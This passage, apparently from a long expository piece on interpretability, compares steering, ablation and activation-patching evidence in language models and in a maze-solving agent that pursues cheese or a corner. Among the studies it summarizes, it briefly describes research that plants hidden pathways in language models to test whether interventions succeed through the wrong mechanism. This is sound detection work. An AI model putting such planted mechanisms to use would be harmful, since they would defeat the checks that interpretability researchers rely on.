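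| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector at the same full size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction at the same full size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The full-size vectors were 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Neither natural-sized edit had much effect. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the one built for the tested task, so the effect there wasn't task-specific.

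In these two cases, the results show that steering did not succeed by restoring the model's natural activations at the edited layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering depends on such large edits. The failure of the one-layer copy also doesn't mean that the models have no natural state for the task. The state could be at another position in the prompt or spread over several layers.

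### The maze edits by the same standard

Shih and colleagues distinguish three things an edit might do: change the answer directly at the output, change what later layers compute, or change a state that later layers then use according to its meaning. Only varying the next operation can establish the third. In the maze, the state would be the position of the cheese, and the test would vary the walls and the mouse's square instead of the next move.

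Retargeting does fairly well on this test, because an edit that simply favored one action couldn't have led the mouse through winding corridors. For a stricter test, one could use two mazes in which the way to the same target begins with a step up in one and a step right in the other, and compute

T = P(step toward the target) − P(step that would be correct in the other maze)

If the edit only pushed the mouse up, it would gain about as much in one maze as it lost in the other, so the average would be near zero. The targets would have to be off the mouse's usual route, because otherwise the unedited agent would score well too.

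The edits differ in how natural they are and in what they can support:

| Edit | Size | Does the mouse's response depend on the maze? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese direction | Natural, with errors where mouse and cheese overlap | Yes, it still navigates | Later layers use information about the cheese |
| Set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 | About nine times its value at real cheese | Yes, it follows corridors to the target | A strong enough signal can supply a destination |
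| Resample eleven channels | Natural values in a new combination | Yes, at decision squares | Position affects the choice at normal strength |
| Set channel 121 to zero | Unclear | Mostly it goes up less | The channel pushes toward one action |

The factor of nine isn't comparable with the 77 and 26 in the language models, because those two figures compare the lengths of whole vectors. The +5.5 edit changes only one activation, while real cheese changes many at once. Dividing the size of the edit by the length of the cheese direction for the same square would give a fairer figure, which could be much lower than nine. Still, the mouse's trips at +5.5 don't show that a value of 0.6 in that activation would have any effect by itself.

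Passing this test would not show that the cheese's position is a goal. The hidden bit is a state by every measure that Shih and colleagues used, but nobody would say that the model has a goal of making it 1. Their criterion distinguishes a state from an answer, but not a belief from a goal. By devaluing the food, researchers could change how much a rat valued a place without moving the food. Nobody has found a state in the maze network that represents the cheese's value separately from its position, so the corresponding edit isn't possible yet.

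### Reaching the right answer by an unnatural route

An edit can produce the expected behavior by activating something the network never uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a network with three hidden units. The network adds up the units' outputs and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two possible inputs. To switch an input from class B to class A, the researchers add the difference between the two classes' average activations, which resembles adding the cheese direction.

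| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works in both cases. In case 2, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural input of class A. In case 1, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the edit in case 1 had reproduced the network's way of recognizing class A.

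The same could happen in the maze network. Suppose a unit in a later layer responds only when channel 55 has a value above 2. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6, so it would never activate this unit, but the +5.5 edit would. The unit might then draw the mouse to the target.

To study how to detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could become active under an edit. Liu and Chen then tested a common method that uses an optimizer to search for the direction that best produces the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", planted pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successful edits, at least for the types of pathway that pushed individual units outside their normal range. The optimizer finds whichever direction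 most easily produces the answer, even if that direction works through a planted pathway. This is also a concern, though a milder one, when a person tries several values and keeps the one that works, as the maze researchers did with +5.5.

On the pronoun task, two standard measures of the distance between edited and natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on planted pathways. A large distance is a reason to investigate an edit, but distance doesn't show whether the edit works through a natural pathway.

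Liu and Chen's own check limits each unit in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits failed this check. That is reassuring, but the check can miss wrong-route successes. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of them when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

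One could adapt the check to the maze by recording the range of activations in the later layers while real cheese draws the mouse to a square, then keeping those layers within that range during the +5.5 edit. If the mouse no longer went to the target, the edit had relied on activity that real cheese doesn't cause. Resampling the eleven channels would be harder to check, because each value is normal by itself even though the cheese signals come from one maze and everything else from another.

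### Failed edits and backup mechanisms

An edit that changes little can also mislead. The removed component may be unimportant, or something else may have compensated for its loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-studied example in the language model GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three components called attention heads help write the name. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one normally scores 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that score by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

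Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each component's effect twice, with the main components present and with them removed:

backup score = effect when the main components are gone − effect when they are present

The method gives a dormant backup a high score and gives zero to a component that does nothing in either condition. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The researchers also prove that some measures of an intact network can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

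In the maze network, setting channel 55 to zero weakened the pull toward cheese only slightly. The other cheese-tracking channels may always produce most of that pull, or they may contribute more once channel 55 is gone. To find out, one could zero channel 88 with channel 55 intact, and again with channel 55 already at zero. Similarly, in the rat experiments, silencing the hippocampus late in training did not reveal that the rats still remembered the place.

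Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They argue that the compensating components were already pushing against the main one, and that removing it merely releases the pressure. They varied the main component's signal gradually, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. Within that range, the contribution of another component to the answer was close to a straight line:

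contribution = b + γλ

If b is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component opposes the answer by 1 in the intact model and supports it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. If a component switched on only after a failure, its effect would stay flat until the signal fell below some threshold. Of the 81 components that could be tested in four language models, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those 68 acted as counterweights. The components were chosen for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other components.

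On either account, removing one component makes it look less important than it is. The accounts differ on whether the pull toward the corner was active in the unedited network. A counterweight would already have been opposing the mouse's trips to the cheese, whereas a dormant backup would have played no part in them until researchers removed the cheese signal.

### When several mechanisms fit the same interventions

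Even edits that work as expected, at natural sizes and with no backups involved, may fail to identify a single mechanism. For example, a network could use different intermediate steps to compute the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It could compute "at least one is true" and "both are true", then check that only the former holds. Or it could compute "only the first is true" and "only the second is true", then check whether either holds.

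In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. They also found many smaller parts of the network that computed XOR by themselves, and more than one valid interpretation of the same part. Some of these alternatives may fail in larger networks, but researchers can't search those exhaustively.

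Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Finding a mechanism that can produce a behavior doesn't show that it is the only one, or that the behavior would stop without it. Steering shows that a direction can control a behavior, but not that the model's own computation depends on that direction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

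Joshi and colleagues separate claims about association, intervention and particular cases. In the maze network, channel 55 is high where the cheese is, which is an association. Raising it elsewhere often redirects the mouse, which is a result of intervention. The claim that the mouse passed a certain piece of cheese because channel 55 was too weak is about a particular case, and needs more support. Researchers can rerun the network on the same image with only that channel changed, which is an advantage over studying animals. But they still have to decide whether to hold fixed or change the ten other channels that carry the cheese's position, and the answer may depend on that choice.

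The maze edits are also consistent with two mechanisms. The network might follow the stronger of two pulls, one toward the cheese and one toward the corner, or it might choose the route that collects the most value along the way, as in the single-goal account that Grietzer and Turner considered. Both accounts predict that hiding the cheese sends the mouse to the corner and that moving the cheese signal to a nearby square draws the mouse there. They predict different results for an edit that lowers the value of the squares on the way to the corner without changing either destination. Nobody has yet found a state in the network that would allow such an edit.

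## Combining the two kinds of test on one agent

Researchers have mostly run each test on the maze agent separately. To combine them, one can list what each account of the mouse predicts for every test, identify which results distinguish between the accounts, and design new tests where the predictions differ.

### Four accounts and ten tests

If the mouse has a cheese goal with limited detection, it goes to any cheese its network detects, and otherwise to the top right, where cheese used to be. If it has a corner routine with a short-range reaction, it moves up and right by habit and turns toward cheese only when the cheese is within a few squares. If it has a corner goal, it treats the corner as its destination and ignores cheese outside the training region. On the mixed reading, both the cheese and the corner attract it.

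Each cell below gives a prediction and then the result. "Partly observed" means that the prediction held in only some of the cases.

| Test | Cheese goal, limited detection | Corner routine, short-range reaction | Corner goal | Mixed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese outside the training region | Usually goes: observed | Goes only from close by: partly observed | Never detours: not observed | Depends on layout: observed |
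| Cheese two squares off the route, near the start | Turns off: not observed | Turns off: not observed | Walks past: observed | Walks past: observed |
| No inner walls and no cheese | No firm prediction | Up and right from everywhere: partly observed | To the corner from everywhere: partly observed | To the corner from everywhere: partly observed |
| Subtract the cheese direction | Goes where cheese used to be: observed | Goes to the top right: observed | No change: not observed | Goes to the top right: observed |
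| Add the cheese direction | More trips to cheese: not observed | Little change: observed | No change: observed | No firm prediction |
| Write in a distant location at +5.5 | Goes there: partly observed | Goes only if its route passes close: partly observed | Ignores it: not observed | Goes less often far from the corner route: observed |
| Write in a natural-sized location, then move a wall | Takes the new route: never tried | Turns only when close: never tried | Ignores it: never tried | Takes the new route if it responds: never tried |
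| Subtract at successive layers | Later directions depend on walls: never tried | Later directions depend on nearness: never tried | No effect at any layer: never tried | Depends on walls, and the corner signal rises: never tried |
| Swap two objects during an edit | Follows the object: never tried | Makes the same turn: never tried | Makes the same turn: never tried | Follows the object, less far from the corner: never tried |
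| Block only the pull to the corner | Still misses distant cheese: never tried | Wanders until cheese is close: never tried | Has no destination: never tried | Reaches distant cheese more often: never tried |

The corner goal does worst. The mixed reading has no outright failures, partly because its predictions are loose. Almost any pattern of choices would fit the claim that the mouse's choice depends on the layout. The mixed reading would deserve full credit only if it came with advance predictions of how strong each pull is in a given maze.

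The result of the wall-free test is hard to reconcile with every account that includes a pull toward the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that in an empty 15 by 15 maze, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only when it was near one of the other edges or corners. In the middle, its moves showed no clear direction. A mouse whose goal was the corner should have headed there from everywhere. But the network never trained on open spaces, and it may need walls to work out where the corner is.

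### How much a result should change our minds

Suppose the mouse walks past distant cheese, and we want to know whether it wants that cheese less or sees it less. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(result | wants it less) / P(result | sees it less)

The table starts from even odds each time. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if it wants it less | Probability if it sees it less | Chance of "wants it less" afterward |
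|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse passes distant cheese | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Subtraction stops a trip to cheese | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Addition changes almost nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| A natural-sized signal draws the mouse to a distant square | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

A result favors one account over the other only if the two accounts predict it differently. Subtraction has a huge effect on behavior but leaves the odds unchanged, because both accounts predict that effect. A mouse on its way to cheese will stop pursuing it if the network can no longer track the cheese, whether the mouse's interest was strong or weak. Addition has almost no effect on behavior, but with these numbers it moves the odds to two to one.

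In the last row, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, so the chance of "wants it less" is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the mouse ignored the signal instead, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.1, and the chance would rise to 89%. The experiment would therefore be worth running whichever result we expected.

Running more mazes doesn't make an uninformative test informative, because a ratio of 1 multiplied by itself a hundred times is still 1. When the test is informative, running more mazes can make us overconfident. If the mouse followed the signal in ten mazes and we treated the results as independent, the odds would be over three million to one in favor of "sees it less". But all ten mazes test the same network, so if we misjudged the probabilities for one maze, we probably misjudged them for all ten.

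The probabilities also have to be set before the result is known. Otherwise, someone could decide afterward which parts of the image the network handles badly, and make any missed cheese look like a failure of detection. Turner wrote down some predictions in advance, such as a 30% chance that his first idea for a top-right direction would work. But that was a forecast about a technique, and applying Bayes' rule requires a separate forecast from each account of the mouse.

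### When internal tests add to behavior

The trained network is a fixed function from images to action probabilities, so nothing researchers discover inside it changes what the unedited mouse would do in any maze. If they had a complete list of images and the resulting probabilities, they could predict all the mouse's behavior without looking at the network's activations.

No one could compile such a list, because there are too many possible mazes. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization* points out that the maze generator always leaves certain squares open. A full-sized maze has 169 of these squares, and the generator can connect them without loops in roughly 10⁷⁵ ways, even before it places the mouse and the cheese. Mini and colleagues based their main behavioral analysis on 5,239 mazes.

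Internal tests are useful when two mechanisms would produce the same behavior in every maze tried so far. An edit can sometimes distinguish them directly. Researchers can also use their knowledge of how the network works to choose new mazes, as they did with the box-pushing network that turned out not to prefer short routes as such.

A similar test is possible with the cheese agent. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* measured how much the cheese changed the network's activations as the mouse moved farther from it. In the later layers, the change became much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. This suggests building mazes in which the walk to the cheese is always ten steps, but the corridor folds so that the cheese is two squares away in some mazes and eight in others. A mouse that reacts to nearby cheese should turn off toward the cheese more often when it is two squares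 away, while a mouse that considers only the length of the walk should do so equally often in all the mazes. The test itself needs no access to the activations, but they help in choosing which distances to compare.

Two mechanisms might also produce the same output for every possible image. Their difference would then matter only to someone planning to edit or retrain the network, since the same change could affect each mechanism differently.

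### When behavior has to come first

Researchers can name an internal state only by finding out what it varies with. They could call one direction the cheese direction because they had two images that differed only in the cheese. Without such a contrast, a name is only a guess, such as calling channel 121 a cheese detector because it looks like one in mazes similar to the training mazes.

The contrasts a researcher chooses also limit how a channel can be labeled. In the key-collecting agent, the same channels respond to all three keys and the gem. The student found this in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* by recording a single trip down a corridor and swapping each item in at the far end at every step. The correlation between the items' activations averaged 0.956 in one late convolutional layer and 0.931 in the next. If the student had compared only mazes with and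 without a blue key, these channels would have looked like blue-key detectors.

To identify a state that reflects how much the mouse wants the cheese, researchers would need pairs of mazes in which the network detects the cheese equally well but the mouse makes different choices. They can check detection with a probe, but they have to watch the mouse to find the different choices. They would therefore naturally start by finding contrasting choices, then look for internal states that differ between them, edit those states, and test the resulting hypotheses in new mazes.

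No published study appears to have run any of the last four tests in the table on the cheese agent, though some have come close.

### Writing in a location, then moving a wall

The edit has to create a state that no ordinary maze would produce. Copying in everything that real cheese adds to the layer halfway through the network would be pointless. If the mouse and the cheese are far enough apart, the result is exactly what the network computes for real cheese in that place, so the experimenter could just move the cheese.

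One way is to take the activation pattern for cheese near the corner, which the mouse reliably pursues, and shift it to a distant part of the grid. Because the convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere, the shifted pattern may closely match the one for real cheese at that spot. A close match would already be evidence against poor detection in the first half of the network. If the patterns differ, the experimenter can run the agent with the shifted pattern and see whether the mouse goes there.

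The experimenter would then move a wall so that the path to the target begins with a step right instead of up, without changing the edit. The wall should be at least 16 squares from the target horizontally or vertically, because a closer wall would affect some of the same activations as the cheese.

If the problem is poor detection in the early layers, the mouse should go to the distant target and take the new route. If the mouse only reacts at short range, it should ignore the target until it gets close, and if its only goal is the corner, it should ignore the target altogether. If the mixed reading is right, the mouse should respond to the target about as often as it responds to real cheese in the same place, and take the new route when it responds.

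As controls, the experimenter could scramble the pattern within the same positions, put real cheese at the target, and apply the move-swap control. Keeping the edit at its natural size is important. In the key-collecting agent, setting the value at one location in a single channel could redirect the agent to a particular item, but most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

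The rebuilt cheese task would be a convenient second testbed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use mazes of a fixed size, which removes one complication, and their software can change the walls without moving the cheese. Some of these changes cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the experimenter would have to discard those mazes.

### Subtracting at successive layers

Turner tried subtraction at many layers while looking for one that worked, but he didn't report the results layer by layer. The network has six residual blocks, so there are six places where the two routes through a block have joined. At each of them, the experimenter could compute a new cheese direction and compare subtraction with deletion:

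r = (change in P(step toward cheese) from subtracting) / (change in P(step toward cheese) from deleting the cheese)

If r is 1, subtraction has the same effect on that step as deletion. The experimenter can check the code by recomputing the direction on every square the mouse visits. The edited activations are then identical to the cheese-free ones, so r must be 1 at all six places, and any other value would mean a mistake in the code.

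If the direction is measured only at the start, r may move away from 1 in later layers, and the reason would be informative. If the network plans a route to the cheese, directions in later layers should stop working in mazes with different walls. If it only reacts to cheese at short range, those directions should depend on how close the mouse is to the cheese and much less on walls elsewhere. If its only goal is the corner, there would be no effect to measure unless the cheese was in the training region. If the mixed reading is right, removing the cheese signal should also strengthen the corner signal.

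The activation measurements in *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* seem to favor a short-range reaction. In the first two of the network's three main stages, the effect of the cheese hardly depended on where the mouse was. From the third stage on, it shrank with distance. But the early result is close to guaranteed, because each activation in those stages depends on a limited patch of the image. The cheese was also in the bottom-left corner, where the mixed reading predicts the weakest pull. Repeating the measurement with the cheese at the top right would be more useful, because a short-range reaction should again fade at about four squares, while the mixed reading predicts a pull that reaches farther.

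The study also suggests trying to find and edit a feature that represents the distance between mouse and cheese. A probe could read this distance almost perfectly from activations halfway through the network (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Making distant cheese register as close, without changing the network's record of where the cheese is, might be the nearest available equivalent to changing the value of the food in the rat experiments. If the mouse then turned toward the cheese, the network must have detected the cheese before the edit too.

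Later layers could also help explain the +5.5 edit. Shih and colleagues added a steering vector to a language model and subtracted it at a later layer. When they subtracted it soon afterward, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not quickly turned it into a lasting state of its own. In the maze network, the spike at +5.5 passes through one more residual block before the grid shrinks. That block's skip connection carries the spike unchanged, so the experimenter could remove it at the end of the block and keep only what the block had computed from it. If the mouse still went to the target, the block must have passed the location on in another form.

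### Swapping objects during an edit

The cheese agent trained with only one kind of object, so a swap test needs a different agent, such as one of those Brown and Young trained on objects of various colors and shapes. One could put a preferred object and a less preferred one at equal distances in two branches, find an edit that reverses the agent's choice, and then swap the objects without changing the edit.

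An edit at one position in the grid stays there when the object moves to the other branch, so the experimenter would have to make the same change at every position in a channel, as the student did with the key-collecting agent. If the edit changed which object the agent wanted, the agent should follow that object to its new branch. If it made the agent favor a direction or a place, the agent should make the same turn as before. To test a version of the mixed reading, the experimenter could repeat the swap at different distances from a corner where the goal had often been in training. If that reading is right, the agent should follow the object less reliably in mazes where the corner pulls it the other way.

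As a control, the experimenter should swap the objects without the edit, since the agent may prefer one branch to begin with.

### Removing each pull in turn

Subtraction can already remove the pull toward cheese, so completing the double dissociation still requires an edit that blocks the pull toward the corner. Hiding the path to the corner would probably not be enough, because the mouse might head for the next most attractive square near the top right.

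The third stage of the network is a better place to look. With no cheese in the maze, the experimenter could search for activations that depend on the direction of the corner. After putting the cheese back, they could discard any that also depend on the direction of the cheese. Setting the remaining activations to their averages over many mazes would remove the information about the corner while keeping each value within its normal range.

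The most informative mazes are those in which the unedited mouse walks past the cheese. If it does so because the corner outweighs the cheese, as in the mixed reading, blocking the pull toward the corner should send it to the cheese. If it passes the cheese because it fails to detect it, the mouse should still miss the cheese after this edit. Under the same edit, a mouse with a corner routine would wander until it came close to cheese, and one with only a corner goal would have no destination. The experimenter should run the two edits separately and then together.

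The experiment needs a control for damage because the network has 15 outputs for only five actions, which Mini and colleagues attribute to using the same architecture for several games. Seven outputs mean "stay put", three each mean left and right, and one each means up and down. If an edit damaged the network so badly that all the outputs became equal, the mouse would stay put 47% of the time and go up only 7% of the time. An edit that only caused damage could therefore reduce upward moves and look as if it had removed a corner goal. To rule this out, the experimenter could average the same number of other activations in that layer and check that the edited mouse still reaches nearby cheese.

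The key-collecting agent may be better suited to the comparison between early and late training used in the rat experiments, because the student saved 60 versions of it over about 800 million training steps.

### Measuring the probabilities

Researchers could estimate the probabilities in the Bayesian example instead of guessing them. They would train agents whose goals and skills they already know, then count how often each kind of agent produces a given test result.

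To produce agents that see distant cheese less, researchers could train with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze and erase it from the image whenever it was more than a few squares from the mouse. To produce agents that want distant cheese less, they could leave the cheese visible, reward reaching the corner as well, and penalize each step. Brown and Young gave their agents 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.1 for each step before that. If reaching either the cheese or the corner earned the point and ended the episode, cheese 12 steps away would earn −0.1 in total and a corner 6 steps away would earn 0.5, so an agent that saw both perfectly well would choose the corner.

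The researchers would then write a distant location into each network. If 18 of 20 agents with limited sight went there, and only 4 of 20 agents with a weaker interest did, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.2, as in the example. With so few agents, these estimates would be rough. The cheese agent may also differ from both groups, because it was trained normally rather than designed to have one particular weakness. Training the new agents with the same network and maze generator would reduce that difference. If the test failed to separate even these two groups, it would not be worth running on the cheese agent.
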